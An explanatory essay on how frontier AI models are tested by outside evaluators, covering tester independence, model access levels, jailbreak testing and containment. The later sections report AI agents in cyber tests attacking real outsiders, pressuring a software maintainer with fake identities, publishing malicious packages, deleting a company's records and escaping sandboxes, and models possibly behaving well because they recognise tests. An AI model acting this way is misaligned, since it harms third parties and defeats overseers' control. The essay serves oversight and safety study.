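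The higher levels require institutions as well as techniques. AAL-2 calls for accredited organisations, but ten months later nobody was accrediting them. A skilled team could do the technical work for AAL-2 today but couldn't fully meet the definition.

### How the conflict of interest builds up

Under the EU Code, and in most voluntary tests, the developer chooses the tester. It can therefore avoid a firm known for harsh reports and hire another. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that missed the top grade at one agency could try another. This gave agencies a reason to be generous, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk.

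The developer usually pays the tester. A contract can guarantee the fee whatever the tester finds, as AEF-1 requires, but the tester may still want the developer to hire it again. It has more to lose if it also sells the developer other services. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, so a strict audit put the consulting fees at risk too. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar testers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they test.

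Some professions also treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A tester with equal income from each client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. That is hard for a specialist in frontier models, because only a few companies build them and not all regularly commission outside tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that testers could also work for clients that don't build frontier models.

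Testers who take no money from a developer still depend on it for access. A nonprofit funded by donations may worry that it will lose early access to the next model if it publishes a damaging report, and a group that specialises in unreleased models could then have nothing to test. The developer can also keep some control during the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that giving a developer too much say over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the evaluators' independence or credibility. It recommends settling access rights beforehand, so that the developer cannot restrict them once evaluators find something worrying.

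Finally, the developer may have a right to approve what the tester publishes, so even a tester who has resisted every earlier pressure may be unable to publish the findings.

The evidence that these incentives distort results comes mostly from finance. In AI, pre-release testing by UK AISI and CAISI has found safety problems that developers then fixed, so voluntary cooperation doesn't always produce flattering results. But both testers are government bodies with their own budgets, so their record is weak evidence of how a small company would behave if it depended on one client for half its income.

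Shareholdings are another difficulty because so many experts have worked for AI developers. AEF-1 excludes anyone who directly owns shares in the company being tested. Brundage and colleagues would ban shareholdings only for lead auditors and let others take part if they disclose theirs, since a complete ban could leave too few qualified people. Former employees of private companies may also find it hard to sell their shares quickly. I find the stricter rule more convincing for anyone who writes the conclusions. I worry less about a chemist who answers one narrow question under an independent lead.

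### Proposals to separate testers from developers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit testers, collect fees from the industry and assign a tester to each job. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient tester, and testers would not lose work for displeasing a developer.

Because the fee is opt-in, the developers most in need of scrutiny could stay out. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and have a separate administrator, independent of developers and testers, manage the money. They borrow from two existing arrangements. Public companies must by law fund the board that oversees American financial auditors, and drug companies pay fees for government review of their products. This version would need legislation.

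Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a quicker approach, in which leading AI companies pay into a shared assessment fund and the Frontier Model Forum convenes the founding members. This would make each tester less dependent on any one company. But the industry would still be funding its own testing, and it could stop paying if it disliked the overall results.

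A federal clearinghouse would also have to be independent of politicians. The Federation of American Scientists favors private testers because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But a government-supervised body that assigns those testers could come under partisan pressure too. Developers also worry that a tester who works for several competitors might carry secrets from one to another.

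The Federation of American Scientists also wants federally funded research centres to assess models under Executive Order 14409. It names four candidates, including Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, which keeps them from taking developers' money, and they have experience in AI and cybersecurity. But they depend on the government, and several already work with the agencies that run the classified tests. They could catch technical mistakes but might hesitate to challenge a sponsor. Their cybersecurity experience also doesn't qualify them to judge biological risks.

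Soder and Oueslati (2025) proposed in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that the European AI Office accredit evaluators for competence, independence and integrity. Developers might share secrets more readily with an accredited evaluator, and a small newcomer could prove its quality without already being well known. The AI Office would first have to write criteria that the field still lacks, and strict criteria could favour the groups that already have contracts.

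Under accreditation, developers would still choose and pay their testers. Credit rating agencies had official government status before 2008, but banks still shopped among them for favorable ratings. I therefore think having a third party assign testers would do more for independence than accreditation, although the third party would still need a way to judge which testers are competent.

### The limits on government testers

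A government institute doesn't need fees from developers, and it may be able to use classified knowledge about weapons or hostile states. But it competes for staff with companies that pay much more, and its political leaders decide what it may test and publish.

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays this from another outlet, which cited several people familiar with the matter. The reported instruction was about publication, so CAISI could continue testing. But other testers couldn't check its work or build on it, and a developer could mention a government test whose results the public couldn't read. National security may justify withholding details of a dangerous ability, but it's harder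 to see why it would justify withholding every report.

The European Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel as evaluators, but the panel has only 60 experts. If each member could spare ten days a year for testing, the panel would provide 600 expert-days. In the earlier invented example, each test took twenty expert-days and ten developers needed 200 tests, so the panel could cover only 30 of them. It seems better suited to choosing which models deserve a closer look and checking other people's tests than to doing most of the testing.

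### When a developer finds no qualified tester

The EU Code makes an exception for developers that search for qualified testers and find none. Without an accreditation scheme, the developer makes the first judgement about who counts as qualified. It also saves time and money if it finds no one, so it has little reason to search hard.

In March 2025, while the Code was still in draft, Soder and Oueslati called for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search turned up no qualified assessor. They argued that guaranteed demand would give new organisations the confidence to enter the market, and that a larger market would lower prices, which would especially help small developers that can't employ every kind of expert themselves. They pointed out that EU law already requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms, even though the market for those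 audits is young too.

The final Code has a similar structure. Soder and Oueslati also wanted the AI Office and member states to build up the market with grants, competitions and other funding, which a code of conduct for developers can't supply.

The exception could still keep the market small. A university group, for example, might be deciding whether to hire five people to test models for biological risks. It would have to pay them before its first contract arrived, knowing that its likely customers could lawfully do without it if they judged it unqualified. If the group therefore decided not to hire, the next developer would be less likely to find a qualified tester, and the exception would again seem justified.

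Without the exception, a real shortage of testers would delay models for reasons unrelated to their safety, or push developers to hire anyone who called themselves an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues warn that requiring more testing than the market can supply encourages corner-cutting. They also think that, by drawing on universities and large professional firms, testers could probably cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but could not cover every developer at the highest level.

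A developer therefore has a weak excuse if it can't find anyone for a basic test lasting a few weeks, and a much better one if it needs years of work with full access to its models. I suspect the exception does less harm to the market than the lack of consequences for a failed search. The AI Office could change that by making developers publish each failed search, including the skills they wanted and why they rejected applicants. It could then challenge poor excuses, and the university group would have some evidence of demand before it hired anyone.

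## Giving testers access to the model, information and time

A developer that has appointed a tester still has to decide what access to provide. The EU Code of Practice asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to explain it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They divide access into the model, information about it, and time, and describe what more of each would let a tester find.

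In January 2026, most outside testers of the leading AI models could only query them. Testers usually received limited information, which they often couldn't verify, and had days rather than weeks for testing.

### From querying a model to changing it

A tester with no access before release has to use the commercial product, so any danger the tester finds has already reached the public. The product's safeguards also hide what the model could do without them, and query limits may leave the tester with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result.

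Black-box access before release lets a tester send prompts and read the answers, but what the tester can learn depends on the version of the model. The version meant for customers may refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, which doesn't show whether it could. A helpful-only model, which has no refusal training, will try to answer, so the tester can measure its knowledge. The tester can study the safeguards separately, for instance by running the same attack with the filters on and off. Some developers also reveal the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can show that a poor answer was a refusal rather than a lack of knowledge.

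Querying a model can still miss dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in a thousand tries (p = 0.001). The chance that a tester sees no dangerous answer in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 37% after 1,000 tries and 5% after roughly 3,000. A tester may have thousands of prompts to check.

Grey-box access can shorten this work. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the developer reveals the logarithms of these probabilities, a tester can feed in a dangerous answer and add them up:

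log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

One calculation gives a figure that would otherwise take thousands of samples to estimate. The figure applies only to one exact wording of an answer, so the tester still has to think of the answers worth checking.

Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as grey-box access. The tester trains the model further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed. This gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. It is especially useful when customers can fine-tune the model themselves, and in that case the AEF-1 standard recommends letting testers do so too.

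With white-box access, a tester can see and modify everything, including activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt. Gradients show how a small change in the input or in those numbers would alter the output, so an attack program can move step by step towards a failure instead of guessing at prompts. Testers can also train simple detectors on the activations to look for signs that the model is lying or deliberately underperforming. White-box access also helps with backdoors, which are hidden triggers, such as an odd phrase, that make a model misbehave only when they appear. A black-box tester would have to guess the trigger.

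The argument that querying a model isn't enough to test it comes largely from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in 2024. They pointed out that testers can try only a limited number of inputs and that testers' assumptions influence which ones they choose. Testers who can't see how a model works may also misjudge why it gave a certain answer. A 2025 experimental study by Che and colleagues supported the argument. According to Charnock and colleagues, the study found that attacks on a model's internals can uncover dangerous abilities that testers miss entirely when they only send prompts and read answers.

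That evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. At the start of 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, so it was unclear how much they would add there.

A developer could also object that an ability is harmless if a tester can reach it only by altering the model, since customers can't alter it. This is a fair point about a chatbot behind good filters, but it is weaker if someone could steal the weights or later find a prompt that has the same effect. White-box tests are best at estimating the worst case, while black-box tests of the finished product come closer to what users will encounter. A regulator needs to specify which of these it wants to measure.

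### What testers need to know about the model

Developers hold four kinds of information that would help a tester: what went into the training data, how they set up the model for users, what their own tests found, and which safeguards they use. Charnock and colleagues describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure for each.

For example, a developer might say only which topics it excluded from the training data and which dual-use topics, those with both peaceful and harmful applications, it kept. That gives the tester a rough idea of what the model may have learned. With substantial disclosure, the developer would also estimate how much dual-use material got past its filters, so the tester would know where to look first. With comprehensive disclosure, the tester could search the data under supervision.

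The test set-up can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. A model may decline a question because of an instruction in its system prompt, the text that a developer puts before every conversation. A tester who hasn't seen the prompt may conclude that the model doesn't know the answer. A model can also perform much better with good scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, so a tester who has to improvise the scaffolding may underestimate the danger.

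Developers have been cautious about sharing their own test results. When METR evaluated a model for OpenAI, the company told it that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This helped, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Full reports and transcripts would let a tester check whether a low score came from a real limit in the model or from a weak test. They could also help with evaluation awareness. Apollo Research raised this concern about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests but may have behaved well partly because it recognised them as tests.

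AI companies have disclosed the most about their safeguards, at least to governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, details of how the safeguards work, known weaknesses, and the scores the filters assigned to prompts. Testers can use those scores to see when a failed attack came close and refine it, whereas a refusal alone gives them almost no guidance.

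### Twenty business days

The Code says at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most of the risks and methods it covers. Testers have often had much less. Anthropic gave outside evaluators one week with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. That September, Apollo Research and UK AISI had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI allowed more time for GPT-5 in August 2025, when the longest external test took two to three weeks.

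In one to three weeks, a team can run public benchmarks, reuse attacks that worked on earlier models and find obvious weaknesses. It usually can't design a new test, build scaffolding suited to the model or repeat a run that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect short tests to miss abilities, though a team without time to recheck a surprising result can also overstate a danger. Short testing periods also make staffing harder.

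A short test can still be useful. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak was a single method of bypassing OpenAI's safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not properly test the final version before release. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but the public had to rely on the company's account.

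The timing of a test can matter as much as its length. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so testers who start four weeks ahead may examine something quite different from what customers get. If they wait for the finished version, they may have only a few days. One solution is to spend most of the time on an early version and keep several days for checking the final safeguards. The developer would then have to stop making changes several days before launch, which it may be reluctant to do.

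More of one kind of access can partly make up for a lack of another. A tester with little time learns more from each query if the developer reveals log-probabilities, and good documentation saves days of guesswork. But a backdoor is still very hard to find by querying a model, even for someone who has read all of its documentation, and a tester with a week may not get through a thousand pages of internal reports.

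### Three access levels and the Code's wording

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. These levels describe what a developer gives testers, whereas the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence an assessment can justify.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might be suitable | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
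| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, chains of thought and filters that the tester can switch off | System prompt, broad facts about training, statements about internal tests, and fairly detailed facts about safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box, adding fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds tool configurations and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with significantly greater abilities | "The state of the art" |
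| AL3 | White-box, adding activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Adds full internal reports and transcripts, the contents of datasets and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result | "More innovative" processes |

The last column is the paper's interpretation of the Code. The Code says that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it doesn't list what access each term requires. The paper works this out from other parts of the Code and from what companies already do. For example, the Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should probably get the same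 before release, since the security risk and the cost are likely to be similar. A company could dispute this, and meeting one of the three standards would not necessarily satisfy the Code.

On this reading, the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of even AL1, because a week is much less than the required 20 business days. AL2 is more ambitious, but companies have provided most of its elements at various times. OpenAI, for instance, offered fine-tuning on custom data and access to log-probabilities in 2023. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

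Tying the levels to current practice makes them realistic, but it also gives developers some control over the standard. If no company offers more than black-box access, black-box access remains best practice. A company might also hesitate to offer more, knowing that regulators could come to expect it from everyone. The AI Office could avoid this by stating what access each kind of test needs, regardless of what companies currently provide. For instance, testing a claim that a model contains no backdoor would require white-box access.

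### What developers stand to lose

A leading model costs a great deal to build, and a copy of its weights would give a competitor or a hostile state most of the benefit. The developer can't get the weights back once they have spread. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A leak like this takes only one copy, so it can happen even when most of the researchers have good intentions.

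Lesser forms of access can leak secrets too. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's size and architecture. Criminals would value a tester's notes on how to defeat the safeguards. They would also value a helpful-only model, which would assist a malicious tester with a cyberattack. Even an honest tester can cause harm by storing a dangerous finding carelessly.

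The developer's staff also have to set up accounts, answer questions, redact documents and watch for leaks, and the people who know how are often the ones preparing the launch. A four-week test can delay a release, and a competitor may launch first. If the test finds nothing, the developer gains little from the delay except a more credible safety claim.

Companies can also fairly complain that the Code went beyond existing practice. Charnock and colleagues found no public record of a leading developer giving outside evaluators more than 20 business days, which is the Code's minimum. Developers and testers also had little experience of running such tests securely. These are reasons to phase in deeper access and agree on security measures, but they are poor reasons to limit a tester to one week of queries, since querying carries few of the risks above.

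### Secure rooms, controlled interfaces and privacy tools

Most of these risks depend on how the developer provides access. Meta sent out the weights, but a developer doesn't have to. A tester can use a controlled interface to request a fine-tuning run or a view of certain activations while the model stays on the developer's servers. For the most sensitive work, testers can use the developer's computers in a secure room on its premises, without taking files away. Accountants, bank inspectors and drug regulators have long examined confidential material under similar restrictions.

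Companies can also use ordinary safeguards such as temporary accounts that close automatically, permissions limited to what the test requires, records of who opened which file, and confidentiality agreements. A single liaison at the company can answer testers' questions and spare the engineers some interruptions. Standard terms such as AEF-1 would save both sides from negotiating each test from scratch.

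Two experimental tools could reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a calculation without letting either side see the other's data, so a tester could keep their questions secret from the developer while the developer kept its weights secret from the tester. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a published score came from a particular model. Both tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on very large models, and current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

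Developers can decide which protections a test needs by using a matrix from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts, including testers, security specialists and people from AI companies, in a project supported by Google. Their matrix sets eight types of access against eight risks. They rate a risk high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access clearly helps an attacker, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table below shows part of the matrix, with a dash for combinations they consider inapplicable.

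| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
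| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Letting testers change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, because someone could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Read access poses the greater risk of theft. A developer can grant the two permissions separately, for instance by letting a tester inspect activations but not change them. It could also let the tester modify a copy that it will never release, which would avoid most of the danger from tampering.

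The matrix also rates the risk of theft through querying as medium. An attacker can send a model huge numbers of prompts and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. So even black-box testing needs some protection, although a company that sells access to the same model already accepts much of this risk from its customers.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some threats are still hypothetical. Their matrix covers private evaluators and independent researchers but leaves out government regulators. It also rates only the risks of access, so a developer relying on it alone could conclude that less access is always better. A better approach is to decide what a test has to find, choose the least access needed to find it, and then use the matrix to pick the protections.

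Hurel and colleagues suggest logging testers' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries, which would help a developer notice someone copying its model. But the logs would also reveal the tester's attacks to the developer. The European Commission can have logging switched off during its own evaluations, while private testers have to negotiate for this. A neutral party could hold the logs instead and open them only if someone suspected a leak.

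### Researchers without an invitation

Many people who find flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer and attack the model through an ordinary account. A company's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so even a careful researcher can violate the terms. The company may then suspend the account, and the researcher also has to worry about legal action. The company may be unable to tell a researcher from a criminal, because both may send exactly the same prompts.

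An account ban can end a project because the researcher can no longer repeat an attack to check that it works, or test whether the company has fixed the vulnerability. The threat of a ban may also discourage researchers from publishing or from studying the most sensitive subjects.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that developers make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on responsible disclosure. Developers would not take legal action against these researchers for their work and would protect them from losing their accounts. Both promises are needed because a company that never sues can still stop a study by closing an account.

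The hard part is deciding who counts as acting in good faith. A developer that makes this decision itself could refuse its critics, but if anyone can claim the protection, criminals will too. A university or another trusted body could vouch for researchers in advance, and an appeals process could restore accounts that a company had closed by mistake. This would still leave out capable people with no institution behind them.

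Hurel and colleagues recommend including safe-harbour provisions in evaluators' contracts. These help testers who have a contract, but uninvited researchers would need the same protection in the terms of service or a public policy. Even then, a safe harbour gives them only the public product, without a helpful-only model, internal documents or early access. It can therefore add many more testers after release but can't replace invited testing before release. Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find.

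### How the UK lost and regained early access

UK AISI, the best-funded government body that regularly tests the leading models, tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But it gets access to unreleased models only because developers agree to share them, and in September 2026 that arrangement broke down for several weeks.

On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. It was available only to American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had released a model without letting the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model, which was released the same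 week.

Anthropic's restriction to American customers doesn't fully explain the decision. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the previous version, Mythos 5, was also limited to selected American organisations, but UK AISI could still test it. Anthropic had since paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident during one of the institute's tests, which may have contributed to the decision.

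On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An administration official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

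The security argument has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a government will want time to repair its own systems before more people get access to it. But British testers would then have to wait, and a developer with a fixed launch date may have no time left for them. They could still test the public version after launch, but they could no longer influence the release.

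The request apparently came without a public legal order, and Anthropic seems to have complied. The company had good reason to take it seriously, because the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make the company withdraw two models. A company in that position may treat an informal request much like an instruction.

The White House soon changed its mind, and on October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international AI safety work. The British government confirmed the next day that the tests would continue. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the reversal, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models.

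Britain regained access through diplomacy, but it has no stronger right to that access than before. A British law could make early testing a condition of selling a model in the country. That would give developers a reason to resist a similar request, but they could also face conflicting demands from two governments, and some might launch later in Britain or not at all. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

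## Setting the scope of a test and keeping it contained

The tester and the developer need a written test plan before testing starts. It sets out the harm under study, the attacker the tester will imitate, the version of the system, whether its safeguards are on, how much effort the tester may put in, and when testing stops. Each choice affects the result, so a reader who doesn't know the plan can't interpret the result.

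### The choices in a test plan

"Cyberattacks" is too broad a harm to test, so testers might instead ask whether a model can help someone break into a small company's network. A narrow question gets a clear answer but misses related dangers, while a broad one means testers examine each danger less thoroughly. A mistake in scope usually shows up as a conclusion broader than the tests support, such as a finding of "low cyber risk" when testers only asked for phishing emails.

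A threat model describes the attacker's skill, money, time and access to the system. Imitating a very skilled attacker gives a better idea of the worst case, but it can lead a developer to fix unusual weaknesses and leave ordinary ones open. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. If testers plan to imitate a teenager with a free account but use attacks that took a specialist two weeks to write, their report describes a different attacker from the one in the plan.

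The tester can examine the bare model or the whole product. Results for the bare model are useful to more people, because thousands of products may run on it. But the product adds filters, tools and other people's data, which can create new weaknesses or hide old ones. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the country on cyber security, argues that capability comes from the engineered system, including its scaffolding, and not from the model alone. A clean report on a bare model can therefore mislead a company that later connects the model to its email. A report on a product, however, may be of little use for judging the next product built on the same model.

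If a test covers both the model's ability and its safeguards, it makes sense to start with the safeguards off. If the model can't do the dangerous task even then, nobody needs to spend weeks attacking its filters. A report full of refusals suggests that the tester skipped this step. It is also a mistake to present a result obtained without safeguards as a danger to the public.

Elicitation should at least match what the imagined attacker could afford. Too little makes a model look harmless, while too much may reveal an ability that no real attacker would pay to bring out, although elicitation methods tend to get cheaper. Insufficient elicitation often shows up as runs that end for technical reasons. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 attacked an outsider in 8% of simulated hacking runs, but often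 reached the limit on how much text it could handle. The researchers warn that longer tests might have produced a higher figure.

The plan also needs a stopping rule that fits within the access period the developer allows. Stopping at the first successful attack saves time, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is. Setting a fixed number of hours or attempts makes it easier to interpret a result in which testers find no failures. Continuing until new attacks stop producing new failures is more thorough, but testers can't know in advance how long that will take. If the report doesn't state the stopping rule, readers can't tell how long the testers searched before reporting that they found nothing.

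### One chatbot and two attackers

In a hypothetical example, two teams use only practice networks to test whether the same chatbot helps people break into a company's network. One team studies misuse by novices and the other studies misuse by experts.

| Part of the plan | Novice test | Expert test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 40 people with no security training | Two professional security testers |
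| System | The public product, with safeguards on | The model with professional hacking tools, with safeguards off |
| Task | Break into one poorly protected network | Break into as many well-protected networks as possible |
| Time | One weekend | Two weeks |
| Result with the chatbot | 4 of 20 people succeed | The experts enter 6 of 8 networks |
| Result without it | 0 of 20 people succeed, using a search engine | The experts enter 5 of 8 similar networks |

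The novices' 20% success rate is a share of people, while the experts' 75% is a share of networks, so the two rates don't show that the chatbot is almost four times as dangerous in expert hands. The experts would also have entered most of the networks without help, so the chatbot added 12.5 percentage points to their result and 20 points to the novices'. These gains aren't comparable either, because the tasks, time and version of the system all differ.

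The reports also require different fixes. A better filter might reduce the novices' successes to zero, but it would not change the experts' result, because the experts worked with the filters off.

The teams could make their figures comparable by using the same networks, chatbot version and time limit. But novices would probably fail on every well-protected network, and experts would get into the poorly protected one with or without the chatbot, so neither team would learn much about its own attacker. A regulator that wants to know about both kinds of attacker needs two tests and should report them separately.

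### Too loose a definition and too narrow a target

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues doubted that an activity as loosely defined as red-teaming could support regulation. A year later, Majumdar and colleagues still found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming.

A written plan partly answers this criticism, because specifying the attacker, the system and the stopping rule makes the exercise definite enough for someone else to judge. But two precise plans can still lead to very different tests, and a precise plan can be a bad one. A law that requires "red-teaming" without specifying what the plan must contain is still open to this criticism.

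Majumdar and colleagues propose separating the routine work from the open-ended search. They argue that much of what companies call red-teaming could follow established security frameworks and run automatically. They also see red-teaming as one part of a wider programme of testing and validation, as does CISA, the US government's civilian cyber security agency. On this view, red-teaming doesn't need to provide assurance on its own. That is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it is little help to a regulator whose rule requires only red-teaming.

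They complain that red teams neglect the systems around a model, and they want red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. While people are using the system, a team would study how it changes their behaviour over time, which a tester can't see in a single conversation. At retirement, the team would examine what happens to stored data and to users who have to switch to something else.

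An outside tester who arrives a month before launch can do little of this. A regulator also cannot check a general-purpose model in every product that uses it, whereas testing the model once can expose weaknesses that all those products would share. Some red teams do test whole systems, as Microsoft's did with the email assistant. Majumdar and colleagues also admit that their approach needs new tools and changes inside companies, and that methods from cyber security may not transfer to AI systems, whose behaviour varies from one attempt to the next.

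Their criticism is strongest for agents, which are models that use tools and carry out many steps without a person approving each one. The damage an agent can do depends on its tools, permissions and network access. A workable compromise would be to test the model both on its own and with at least one realistic set of tools, but realistic tools also make the test more dangerous.

### When a test reaches outsiders

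Tests of agents are harder to contain than tests of chatbots, because an agent that fails may affect a stranger's computer, while the harmful text from a chatbot can be kept private.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to solve a challenge such as retrieving protected data. The institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could do, and both choices were common in the field.

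In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

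The actions began on July 25, and the institute's security team noticed on July 28, when data left a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents or told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to complete by permitted means.

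Later experiments suggest that clearer instructions aren't enough. Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. An instruction in the original prompt might be more effective than one in a summary, but a failure rate near 12% would be far too high for a boundary that protects outsiders.

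The same researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Some of the newer models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. A tester can't know beforehand whether an unreleased model will try to attack outsiders.

Anthropic had reported a different kind of failure on July 30. An outside partner had built hacking exercises in which the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic eventually identified four incidents. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to get into a security company's database. In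 another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

OpenAI's test environment was meant to be sealed, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape during an evaluation. The incident also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Järviniemi and colleagues cite further incidents with models from Meta and Google. So an agent can reach outsiders because the tester opened a connection on purpose, someone left one open by mistake, or the model broke out. A rule against internet access fully addresses only the first case.

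### Isolation and what it costs

If a government makes such tests compulsory, agents will run without their usual filters in more places, and each new tester could make a configuration error. Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards won't reliably catch the resulting incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which involved six runs. Someone who read a random 1% of those transcripts would have had about a 94% chance of missing all six runs (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94).

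Anthropic has since resumed the outside cyber tests that it had paused, and it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a procedure, which Anthropic sets out roughly as follows:

1. Run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
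2. Under close supervision, ask the model to look for flaws in the sandbox and then to try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox.
3. Confirm that the agent can solve the task by permitted means.
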